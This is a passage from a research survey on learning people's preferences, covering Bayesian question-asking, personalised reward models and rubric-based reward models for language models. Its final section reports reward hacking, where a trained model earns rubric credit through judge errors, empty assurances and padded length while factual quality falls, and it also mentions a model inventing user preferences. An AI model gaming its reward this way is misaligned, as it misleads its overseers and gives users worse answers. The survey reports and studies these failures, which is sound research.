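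A feature may also be on the list but missing from the demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates so hard on keeping a cup upright that they pay no attention to the laptop. In their model, each feature has a weight θ for how much the person cares about it and a number β for how much attention they pay to it:

P(path) ∝ e^(β₁ × θ₁ × f₁ + β₂ × θ₂ × f₂ + …)

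Behaviour depends only on the product of β and θ, so if β is zero, someone who cares a lot about the laptop moves the same way as someone who doesn't care at all. This is a small example of the general problem that observers can't separate a person's values from their mistakes using behaviour alone.

Merker and colleagues' program looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the feature, requests new demonstrations that take it into account, and gives those more weight when estimating how much the feature matters. In simulation, it started with ten demonstrations and requested up to five more. It generally recovered the reward faster than a program that chose which features to name at random.

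They also tested the questions with a physical robot arm and 12 real people, who each gave three demonstrations per task. When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the robot gave no guidance, the reward got worse by 0.018, and when it only showed its current behaviour, the reward got worse by 0.016. The effect is small but statistically clear. However, the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the method for detecting what to ask about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this detection method and studies how the robot should resolve the uncertainty.

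These methods answer only part of the objection. Merker and colleagues' program, like its successor, can find only features already on its list. Bobu and colleagues' test can reveal that a feature is missing from the list, but only after someone corrects the robot, and a clumsy push lowers the robot's confidence just as a missing feature does. A person must then teach the feature, and Bobu and colleagues note that few people would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort. If nobody notices the robot doing something harmful, none of these methods will add the feature that would prevent it.

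An end-to-end network could in principle discover a feature that nobody has named. But it can only use information in its inputs, and it can fail even when they contain everything it needs, as happened with Tien and colleagues' scratching robot. Testing the network on held-out comparisons may not reveal that it has learned the wrong feature, because it can predict over 90% of them correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

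## Learning one person's preferences in a few questions

Someone who asks an assistant how to treat lower back pain will answer only a few questions before they want a reply. A physical therapist may want anatomical detail and a patient may want plain instructions, but neither is likely to mention this unprompted. The assistant has to decide what to ask and then guess the person's other preferences.

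Bayesian elicitation uses explicit structure both to choose questions and to learn from the answers. The program assigns a probability to each set of preferences the person might have. It starts with a prior and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each answer. It chooses each question by calculating how much the answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences.

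### One update and one choice of question

Suppose half of all users are casual readers and half are formal ones. Data from earlier users show how often each type wants three things:

| The user wants | Casual | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational tone | 90% | 20% |
| Worked examples | 60% | 50% |
| Humour | 70% | 10% |

The program asks a new user about tone, and the user says no. Bayes' rule gives:

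P(casual | no) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

The chance that this user wants humour falls from 40% to 17%, although the program never asked about humour.

To choose between questions, the program measures its uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂)

Entropy is 1 bit when the two types are equally likely and 0 when one type has probability 1. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. A "yes" to the tone question, which has a probability of 55%, raises the probability that the reader is casual to 82% and leaves 0.68 bits of entropy. A "no" leaves 0.50 bits.

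information gain = 1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50) = 0.40 bits

The program asks about humour because the answer would yield 0.30 bits of information about the user's type, compared with only 0.007 bits for the question about worked examples. The two answers are equally hard to predict, since 55% of users would say yes to each question. But both types of user answer the question about worked examples in nearly the same way, so it reveals almost nothing about which type the user is.

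This rule looks only one question ahead. It also rewards information about the user's type even when that information would not change the assistant's reply.

### How CAPE works

CAPE is a system of this kind, and it uses a model that Bose and colleagues fitted to other users' complete preference profiles. They tried a version with user types, like the example, but a set of linear regressions predicted better in every domain they tested. Each regression predicts how a user would rate one criterion, such as a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its inputs are whether the program has asked about each of 14 other criteria and what the user answered. With a constant, each regression has 29 weights, which makes about 12,000 weights for about 400 criteria. The regressions are Bayesian, so they also give an uncertainty for each prediction, which the program uses to choose its next question.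 CAPE does not retrain anything for a new user.

They tested CAPE on simulated users from the benchmark in *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), where language models invented personas and played them. The users wanted help with medical exam questions, competition mathematics, commonsense questions or social situations. Each of these four domains had 100 problems, with 50 users per problem. CAPE covered 15 criteria for each problem, but a user typically cared about only two to four.

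Each method that asked questions asked five and then wrote a preference profile. GPT-4.1 used the profile to write a personalised answer, then judged how well that answer fitted the user's true preferences. A score of 0 means the answer was no better than a generic one, and 100 means it was as good as one based on the true profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Commonsense | Average |
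|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Language model with reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Same language model, prompted only | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |

The language model was Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning improved it enormously, but it still finished 12 points behind the regressions.

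### Where CAPE's lead comes from

The population average assigns every user the average user's preferences. It beat the reinforcement-learned model in three of the four domains and trailed CAPE by only 4 to 6 points. So 7 points of CAPE's 12-point lead are achievable without asking any questions, and the questions add only about 5.

The highest efficiency ratio, over 15 to 1, mostly reflects the weakness of the reinforcement-learned model. It comes from the social and commonsense domains, where that model still trailed CAPE's one-question score after 15 questions. In those domains, the model scored worse with five questions than the population average, which requires no questions.

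When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between criteria from CAPE, its score stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. This makes sense, because five random questions about 15 criteria would on average cover only one of the three that a typical user cares about.

The choice of questions mattered much less. In this experiment, CAPE would have done almost as well without using information gain to choose them. Random questions scored only 0.01 lower than the best selection rule on a five-point scale, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. Bose and colleagues put the benefit of selection at one fewer question per user.

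They blame the rival's low score partly on its rigid questions. When eight users with entirely different preferences gave it the same psychiatric case, it asked all of them the same first three questions. In mathematics, its next question never depended on the user's answer. But if random questions work well for CAPE, a fixed list is unlikely to be the main problem. How the language model used the answers probably mattered more. It was instructed to list only preferences that the conversation gave evidence for, and GPT-4.1 was instructed to use "neutral defaults" for anything not discussed. CAPE instead predicted a preference for every criterion. The comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of guessing, which helps when a population's preferences are predictable.

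The training signals also differed. The language model learned from one score per conversation and CAPE from a label for every criterion, although both signals came from the same profiles. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment compares two kinds of supervision. It does not include a neural network trained on the detailed labels, which might have matched the regressions. The result is good evidence for collecting detailed labels, but weaker evidence that a small structured model uses them better than a large flexible one. Bose and colleagues suggest a fairer test of reinforcement learning, which would keep the regressions, train a policy only to choose the questions, and reward it after each answer.

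They also made the task harder by removing criteria that appeared in at least 10% of the problems. This may have hurt the reinforcement-learned model more than CAPE, since a fixed list of questions works best when many users care about the same things.

### The argument about exponential data

Bose and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning has a more basic problem, which is that a single score at the end of a conversation does not show which questions helped. The learner therefore has to try a large share of the possible question sequences. With 20 criteria and five questions, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16, or about 1.9 million, sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the number of questions. The number of complete profiles needed to fit the regressions grows only in proportion to the number of weights, regardless of how many questions the program will later ask.

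The exponential growth comes from treating every possible history of questions and answers as a separate situation that the learner has to explore. The cited lower bounds grow only polynomially with the number of situations. A language model uses the same weights in every situation and already represents a question about jokes as similar to one about humour, so it doesn't start from nothing each time. The count also treats each ordering of the same five questions as a new sequence. If order doesn't matter, the 1.9 million sequences shrink to 15,504 sets. Since random questions did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, there was little to gain from searching through these sets.

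The favourable half of the argument also assumes that the regressions have roughly the right form and that somebody supplies complete profiles, which takes far more than five questions per person. The argument gives a sound reason to prefer detailed labels when a designer can get them, but it does not prove that a language model trained by reinforcement learning needs exponentially many conversations.

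### Who wrote the structure

The handcrafted theories of gambling describe how people choose, whereas CAPE's designers supplied only the list of criteria, the rating scale and the assumption that one rating is a weighted sum of the others. This is still a lot of structure, but it specifies little about what people want.

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 generated the personas, their preferences and the scoring rubrics, so the correlations that CAPE exploits may partly reflect language models' stereotypes about, say, engineers and artists. Real people could be less predictable, which would leave CAPE with less to infer from each answer. The benchmark's developers asked three people to judge which criteria were relevant in 20 scenarios. Their majority vote matched the benchmark's labels 61.5% of the time. Guessing would have matched about 50%, because half the criteria were labelled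 relevant.

### Language models inside the Bayesian calculation

CAPE can ask only about criteria on its list. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, removed the list and let a language model supply the possible preferences. At each turn, their method does the following:

1. The language model writes a varied set of guesses about the person, each a paragraph describing their taste in films.
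2. The program discards guesses that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely.
3. The language model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For every question and every guess, it gives the probability of each answer.
5. The program calculates the information gain of each question and asks the best one.

Entropy is very hard to estimate for paragraphs but easy for a few possible answers, so the method uses an equivalent formula:

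information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the person's tastes were known

For the question about worked examples above, this gives 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 bits, as before. Earlier methods mostly used only the first term. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a question about favourite ice cream flavours. These vary a lot between people, so the answer is hard to predict, but it reveals nothing about which films a person likes.

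The researchers tested the method most thoroughly on the guessing game 20 Questions. When the targets were animals, OpenAI's GPT-4o found the answer 45% of the time when simply prompted to ask good questions and 93% of the time with the full method. Success fell to 25% when GPT-4o updated its guesses itself, without step 2, because it kept producing guesses that earlier answers had ruled out. Having the program calculate the information gain to choose each question also clearly mattered, unlike in CAPE. When GPT-4o chose from the same candidate questions itself, it succeeded 70% of the time.

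The film test had 200 simulated users and five questions. A language model playing the user rated ten recommended films from 1 to 5. The method's recommendations got higher ratings than those from prompting alone, but the margin was smaller than in the guessing game. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer was no better than prompting. The method's benefit was clearest when one language model asked the questions and a different one answered. This is closer to questioning real people, whose answers the model cannot predict perfectly.

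*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The system searches for the settings a person likes best, such as the dimensions of a car's frame, when each trial is expensive. The person comments on the results in ordinary language, and the language model uses all the comments to judge which result in each pair the person would prefer, for up to 64 pairs per round. The system then fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that includes a measure of its own uncertainty, to these judgements to estimate the person's utility function and select the next trials.

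Across ten test problems, LILO did better in the early rounds than systems that learned from exact comparisons or even from the true utilities. A single comment could be more useful than 8 to 16 comparisons, because a request to keep the car light even if that makes it somewhat less safe applies to every pair of results. LILO's lead shrank as the other systems gathered more data. Language models that chose the trials by themselves often started well but then stopped improving. LILO also worked better when its language model compared pairs of results than when it scored each one.

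The value of a comment is probably overstated, because a language model simulated the person and had a written description of the true utility function. Real people often cannot describe their trade-offs that well. But the system does not depend on a fixed list of options. According to Kobalczyk and colleagues, a 2024 method by Handa and colleagues also used a language model to elicit preferences, but only over a limited set of options with features specified in advance.

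### Teaching a language model to update

Another way to combine the two approaches is to use a Bayesian program as a teacher. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first measured how well language models learn a traveller's preferences. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the simulated traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, stops and price. A traveller could strongly or weakly like or dislike high values of each feature, or not care about it. Excluding the traveller who cares about nothing leaves 624 possible travellers. They compared the models with a Bayesian program that gave every possible traveller the same prior probability and ruled out those whose preferences conflicted with the choices so far.

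| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round, and increasing the number of rounds from five to 30 did not help much. People acting as the assistant did worse than the best language models, so the task is hard without explicit calculation.

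The simulated travellers always chose the flight with the highest weighted sum of features, exactly as the Bayesian program assumed. No assistant would have that advantage with real travellers. The program's 81% is therefore the highest score any assistant could expect after five rounds in this simulation, but it doesn't show that explicit structure would predict real travellers this well.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller language models to imitate an assistant. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which is often wrong in early rounds.

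| Language model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 37% | 53% | 68% |

All figures are for the final round. The models learned more from Bayesian guesses, which could be wrong, than from correct answers. This is probably because nobody could work out the correct answer in the first round from the available evidence, so training on it adds noise. The Bayesian guess always follows from the evidence, so a model that imitates it has a consistent rule to learn. As with pretraining on BEAST's predictions, the model is trained on what a theory predicts, but here the theory describes how to learn about a person rather than how people choose.

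The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at online shopping with real products, where a complete Bayesian model would be very hard to write. This is the strongest argument for the approach, because a designer needs explicit assumptions only for a simple task, and the language model may then apply the method to harder ones.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these models had learned more than the right outputs. On new conversations, the version of Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses made the same choice as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Its mistakes were also more sensible, since it usually favoured the program's second choice over its third. The estimate of the traveller's preferences that the researchers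 decoded from its middle layers was closer to the Bayesian program's than the one they decoded from the other version. When they transplanted these internal estimates into the other version, its choices became more Bayesian, though less so than those of the model the estimates came from. So the training seems to have improved both the model's estimates and its use of them.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, November 2026) extended this approach to choosing the questions. In one of its tasks, the assistant asks a simulated user ten times which of two films they prefer, then recommends one of 40 other films. A score of 0 means the recommendation is the user's favourite, and a random choice would score about 0.5.

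| Assistant | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, untrained | 0.50 |
| Best language model in a 2025 benchmark | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 trained on the Bayesian program | 0.10 |
| Bayesian program | 0.07 |

The trained model wrote down its estimate of the user's preferences before each question. Models trained only on the questions and the final recommendation gathered useful answers but could not use them to make a good recommendation. Models trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter language model also did clearly worse than those trained to imitate the Bayesian program.

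In this study, training on questions chosen by information gain was consistently better than training on random ones, which seems to conflict with CAPE. The preferences may explain the difference. The simulated film fans' tastes for the eight film attributes were independent of one another, so an answer about one attribute didn't help predict the rest, whereas in CAPE almost any answer helped predict the others. Choosing questions well probably matters most when a population's preferences have little structure to exploit.

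The flight skill carried over to choosing hotels, which is a similar task. The film skill did not carry over to a new type of task, but the other tasks in that study, decoding hidden circuits and guessing words, were less similar. Bayesian teaching may therefore help a model apply a method to similar problems without giving it a general ability to learn about people.

### Whether newer language models have closed the gap

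The PrefDisco benchmark let 21 language models ask up to five questions before answering a problem. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and type of problem, the answers suited the user less well than generic answers. The best result closed 40% of the gap between a generic answer and one based on the user's full profile. The models asked about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But making them ask more worsened the results in mathematics and science. Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems without it, 61.8% when they were given the profile and 60.1% when they had to discover it. CAPE's score measures only the fit to the user's preferences, so it would not reveal a loss of accuracy.

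These scores are not directly comparable with CAPE's, because the models had neither a list of criteria nor data on other users. The models are also old, none newer than Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The slightly newer *BayesBench* (2026) reports that larger open models sometimes overreact to evidence about a coin, predicting more extreme outcomes than Bayes' rule allows, but the largest model it tested had only 70 billion parameters.

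*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can tell when a missing preference matters. For example, an assistant doesn't need to ask how a group ranks two apartments if it would choose the same apartment either way. Astra made the right decision in 93% of 4,320 such problems. In 303 of its 321 errors, it should have acted but instead asked a question, proposed changing the requirements, or gave an unreadable reply. When the researchers spelled out what a reply had to contain, Astra handled both versions of a problem correctly in 98% of matched pairs, up from 77%. On problems where it did need to ask or change something first, it then finished 99% correctly.

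The typical failure has therefore changed from asking too little to intervening unnecessarily, though the two tests are too different to measure the change. Astra's results suggest that frontier models now reason well about explicitly stated preferences. They do not show whether CAPE would still lead, because the problems don't require inferring one person's preferences from other people's, and the study did not include a Bayesian method for comparison.

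Better reasoning would probably close much of the gap caused by poor updating, since even an 8-billion-parameter model came close to its Bayesian teacher after training. But it would not replace population data. A language model can predict from its training text that people who like jokes dislike formal definitions, but it cannot determine how strong that tendency is among a particular service's users without those users' answers.

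### What real people would change

All of these experiments used simulated users, which can hide failures as well as simplify the task. When Bose and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learned model with more talkative simulated users, it began its questions with "You mentioned" and invented preferences that the user had never stated. Training never corrected this because the simulated users didn't object, as real people probably would have.

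Real answers are also noisier. Suppose a fifth of the answers to the tone question are coin flips. The expected information gain then falls by about 40%, from 0.40 to 0.24 bits. A program that doesn't allow for this will also be overconfident, putting the chance of a casual reader at 82% after a "yes" when it should be 76%. Noise would hurt CAPE's questions but not the population average, as long as the careless answers cancel out across many users. CAPE's lead is only 4 to 6 points, so asking real people five questions may well do little better than asking none. It is more encouraging that 28 volunteers preferred Shenfeld and colleagues' personalised answers, but they had each compared 15 pairs of answers instead of describing their tastes.

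## Reward models for language models built from written criteria

A developer training a chatbot can collect far more than five answers, but needs a reward model that can score any reply to any prompt. Developers usually fit one network to comparisons from many people. Some newer methods instead score replies on a list of written criteria and need few or no human comparisons.

### From one score to a list of criteria

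An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, and training fits the scores to comparisons between answers using the Bradley–Terry rule. The rule doesn't specify what makes an answer good, so the network has to learn that from the comparisons. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) call the standard method data-hungry in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. They keep the network and try to use less data by choosing more informative comparisons.

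A rubric is a list of written criteria with a weight for each. A language model, called the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula combines its decisions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one, which ignores the minus signs on the weights of bad properties:

reward = (weights of good properties present + weights of bad properties absent) / sum of all weights

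Suppose someone asks how to treat lower back pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need a doctor | 5 | Yes | No |
| Advises staying active | 3 | No | Yes |
| Promises a complete cure | −2 | No | Yes |

Answer A scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, and answer B scores (0 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.3. Anyone who disagrees can see which criterion made the difference. If the first criterion's weight were 1 instead of 5, both answers would score 0.5.

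A rubric score is the same weighted sum as in the basic model, but its features are much harder to compute. A few lines of code can count words, whereas checking that an answer lists the right warning signs takes medical knowledge. The judge gets that knowledge from pretraining, so when a rubric works well, its success may be due to the judge rather than the criteria.

### Where the criteria come from

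People can write the criteria themselves. Physicians did so for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, used a language model to check replies against short written statements, such as "the refusal contains an apology". The method then added the weighted result to an ordinary reward model's score.

Writing criteria for every prompt by hand is slow, so developers often ask a language model to propose them. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) first generated answers of varying quality to each instruction. A model with 72 billion parameters then wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways such answers could fail, each with a weight from 0 to 100. Checklists written from the instruction alone were less useful for training.

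Developers can also extract criteria or their weights from preference data. Compositional preference models (2023) use a language model to score answers on a fixed list of properties, such as readability, and logistic regression to fit the weights to comparisons. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) applies a similar regression to images, but a language model proposes the criteria. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, like the one Yao and colleagues studied, then removes most of the criteria by setting their weights to zero.

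### Seventy comparisons against 26 million

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extract the criteria without fitting any weights. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads one comparison and writes criteria that explain why the preferred answer is better.
2. A judge applies these criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong answer, the language model revises them, up to ten times.
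3. The program pools the criteria and keeps a set that overlaps as little as possible in meaning.
4. It repeats this with ten new comparisons at a time and stops when new criteria mostly repeat old ones.

The program stopped after 70 comparisons from a set made by humans. It had about 60 criteria and grouped them under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity. The judge uses this list to pick the better answer, so it also determines how much each criterion counts.

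The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can identify the better answer. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are language models with 8 billion parameters, and Skywork is a family of ordinary reward models.

| Model | Comparisons used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as judge, no criteria | 0 | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with five example comparisons | 5 | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with a hand-written judging prompt | 0 | 78.9% |
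| Qwen3-8B with extracted criteria | 70 | 80.9% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, no criteria | 0 | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extracted criteria | 70 | 45.4% |
| Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B | about 40 million | 86.5% |

Xie and colleagues describe the result for Qwen3-8B as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. But the hand-written prompt, which used no comparisons, also beat the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8% over four benchmarks with no criteria, almost the same as that Skywork model's 82.0%, and 84.6% with the extracted criteria. Most of the saving in comparisons therefore came from the pretrained judge. The judge also used more computation, because it reasoned in writing and voted ten times on each RewardBench 2 question.

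The results for Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion. The criteria hardly helped it as a judge, while a reward model built on it and trained on tens of millions of comparisons scored 86.5%. That reward model averaged 90.9% over the four benchmarks, higher than any judge with extracted criteria, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 88.9%. So the crossover point depends heavily on the judge. With Llama, ordinary training on 40 million comparisons did far better than the criteria, but with Qwen, ordinary training on 26 million still did worse. The study doesn't locate the crossover more precisely because it didn't train ordinary reward models on 70 or 7,000 comparisons.

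It is also unclear how much the 70 human comparisons contributed. When Xie and colleagues extracted criteria from comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled, Qwen3-8B averaged 84.4%, only 0.2 points lower. They conclude that a small set of principles governs human preferences. This is plausible for standards that nearly everyone shares, such as accuracy, but 70 comparisons could hardly represent all the ways people disagree.

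### What the criteria add

The effect of explicit structure is clearest when the same model judges with and without criteria. Qwen3-32B wrote the criteria in these experiments, so the smaller Qwen3-8B's improvement may come partly from the larger model's knowledge. But Qwen3-32B also improved when it judged with its own criteria, from 75.6% to 82.3% on RewardBench 2. Written criteria can evidently help a model apply knowledge it already has. A random selection from the extracted criteria reached 79.1%, so just over half of the gain didn't depend on choosing them carefully.

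*C2* (2026) reports that rubric training can partly replace getting criteria from a larger model. It trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 comparisons, along with examples of helpful and misleading rubrics. The resulting model averaged 78.5%, matching a reward model that had no rubric training but used criteria from Qwen3-32B.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether criteria also produce better training data. They generated two answers to each of 130,000 instructions. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on every item of the instruction's checklist, and small programs checked exact requirements such as the number of commas. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences and, without using any human comparisons, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring answers.

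The baselines were a single overall score from the same judge, given without a checklist, and two ordinary reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether answers meet stated requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates on general requests.

| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 71.4% | 78.1% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
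| Judge with one overall score | 70.3% | 76.1% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| Judge with checklists | 75.3% | 84.1% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| Skywork | 69.5% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| ArmoRM | 70.4% | 83.5% | 50.8% | 37.6% |

Without checklists, the judge's preferences made the trained model slightly worse on all four benchmarks. The judge had the same knowledge with and without checklists, so that knowledge can't explain the difference. The programs explain only part of the difference, because the model still scored 73.8% on FollowBench when the researchers left them out.

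However, the paper's title overstates the result. Skywork beat checklists on both general benchmarks, by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Checklists did best when the instruction stated what the answer had to contain, which is also when criteria are easiest to write.

Checklist scores were also worse at predicting preferences. On the safety questions of the original RewardBench, their accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Yet training with checklists gave better results on FollowBench and InFoBench. Razin and colleagues proved that a less accurate reward model can be more effective for training.

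### Placing each user in a small shared space

Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorization, described at the start, keeps the weighted sum but doesn't name the criteria. All users share a small set of learned scoring functions and differ only in their weights, so a few comparisons may be enough to estimate a new user's weights.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, published a simpler version. It takes the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each answer and learns a few weighted sums of them. A new user's comparisons determine only how to mix those sums. The table gives the published accuracy for new users, alongside a reward model that gives everyone the same score:

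| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | Same score for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM (conversations with chatbots) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

These figures are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the right answer from its punctuation. When they formatted both answers alike, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the existing reward model it started from. Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected the published results.

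Eldagla and colleagues then built a model that separates shared tastes from personal ones:

user's weights = population's weights + user's deviation

Training penalises large deviations, which pulls each user's weights towards the population's, much as the hierarchical model of moral judgement did. They tested the new model on 200 users of the Community Alignment dataset, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. The existing reward model was right 64% of the time, LoRe about 61% and the new model 67%. But setting every user's deviation to zero changed the new model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, deviations fitted to five comparisons gave accuracy 1.2 points lower than the population's weights alone, and even 50 comparisons gave no improvement. The personal weights didn't reliably help on PRISM either.

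The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. With simulated users who often disagreed about the same answers, personal weights were right 91% of the time, and a single set of weights was right 52% of the time. Differences between real users may be weaker, or the 4,096 numbers may not capture those differences because the numbers come from a reward model built to give everyone the same score. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* offers some support for the second explanation. It retrains a small language model instead of using fixed numbers, and reports better predictions than a single shared score on three datasets, including PRISM.

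The evidence for Shenfeld and colleagues' method comes mostly from simulated users, whose tastes combined two traits from a list of seven. With five answers per user, the method scored 77%, about the same as the 78% of VPL, a rival method that uses a network to infer a user's tastes from all their answers at once. With 20 answers, it scored 85% and VPL scored 80%. On an expanded version of PRISM with simulated raters, its replies beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers. Replies based on instructions that the PRISM participants had written themselves did so only 61.9% of the time.

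Their study of 28 volunteers is harder to interpret given Eldagla and colleagues' results, because it included no answers fitted to the volunteers' average taste. Some of the 67% win rate over GPT-4o's default answers may therefore reflect preferences the volunteers shared.

Comparisons may not be the best evidence about a new user. A small ranking model in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used a content profile of each user and none of their comparisons, yet scored higher on three datasets than both LoRe and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues. A larger general-purpose model may not make up for missing personal information. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that a reward model's size was a poor guide to how well it predicted individual preferences.

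### When training exploits the criteria

A language model produces many thousands of answers during training, and some will get high scores from the judge without being good. In the back-pain example, a third answer would score 1.0 if it listed the warning signs, advised staying active and promised no cure, even if it also rambled for 2,000 words and recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

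*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking happens when training increases the judge's bias while true quality stays the same or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias can't explain this. If a judge overrated every answer by the same amount, its scores would not rise while a stronger judge's scores fell.

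Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, and three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three checkers rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

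Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, merely implied the required claim, or covered the right topic without making the right point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high scores for empty assurances. In the back-pain example, such a judge might credit an answer that promises to cover the warning signs but never lists them.

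Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require stronger checkers. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. With the weaker judge, this likelihood stopped rising around when the checkers' scores peaked, although the judge's scores kept climbing.

A better judge does not fix an incomplete rubric. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

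The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the checkers that rated the longer answers lower were language models.

Language models can also learn to exploit ordinary reward models during training. On Arena-Hard, the score of the model trained on Skywork's preferences fell from 55.1% to 50.3% after correction for style, including length. With the same correction, the score of a model that Xie and colleagues trained with their extracted criteria rose from 54.2% to 57.0%. Those criteria included conciseness, which may be why the model didn't learn to win by writing more. Xie and colleagues took the Skywork figures from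 the checklist study, though, so differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

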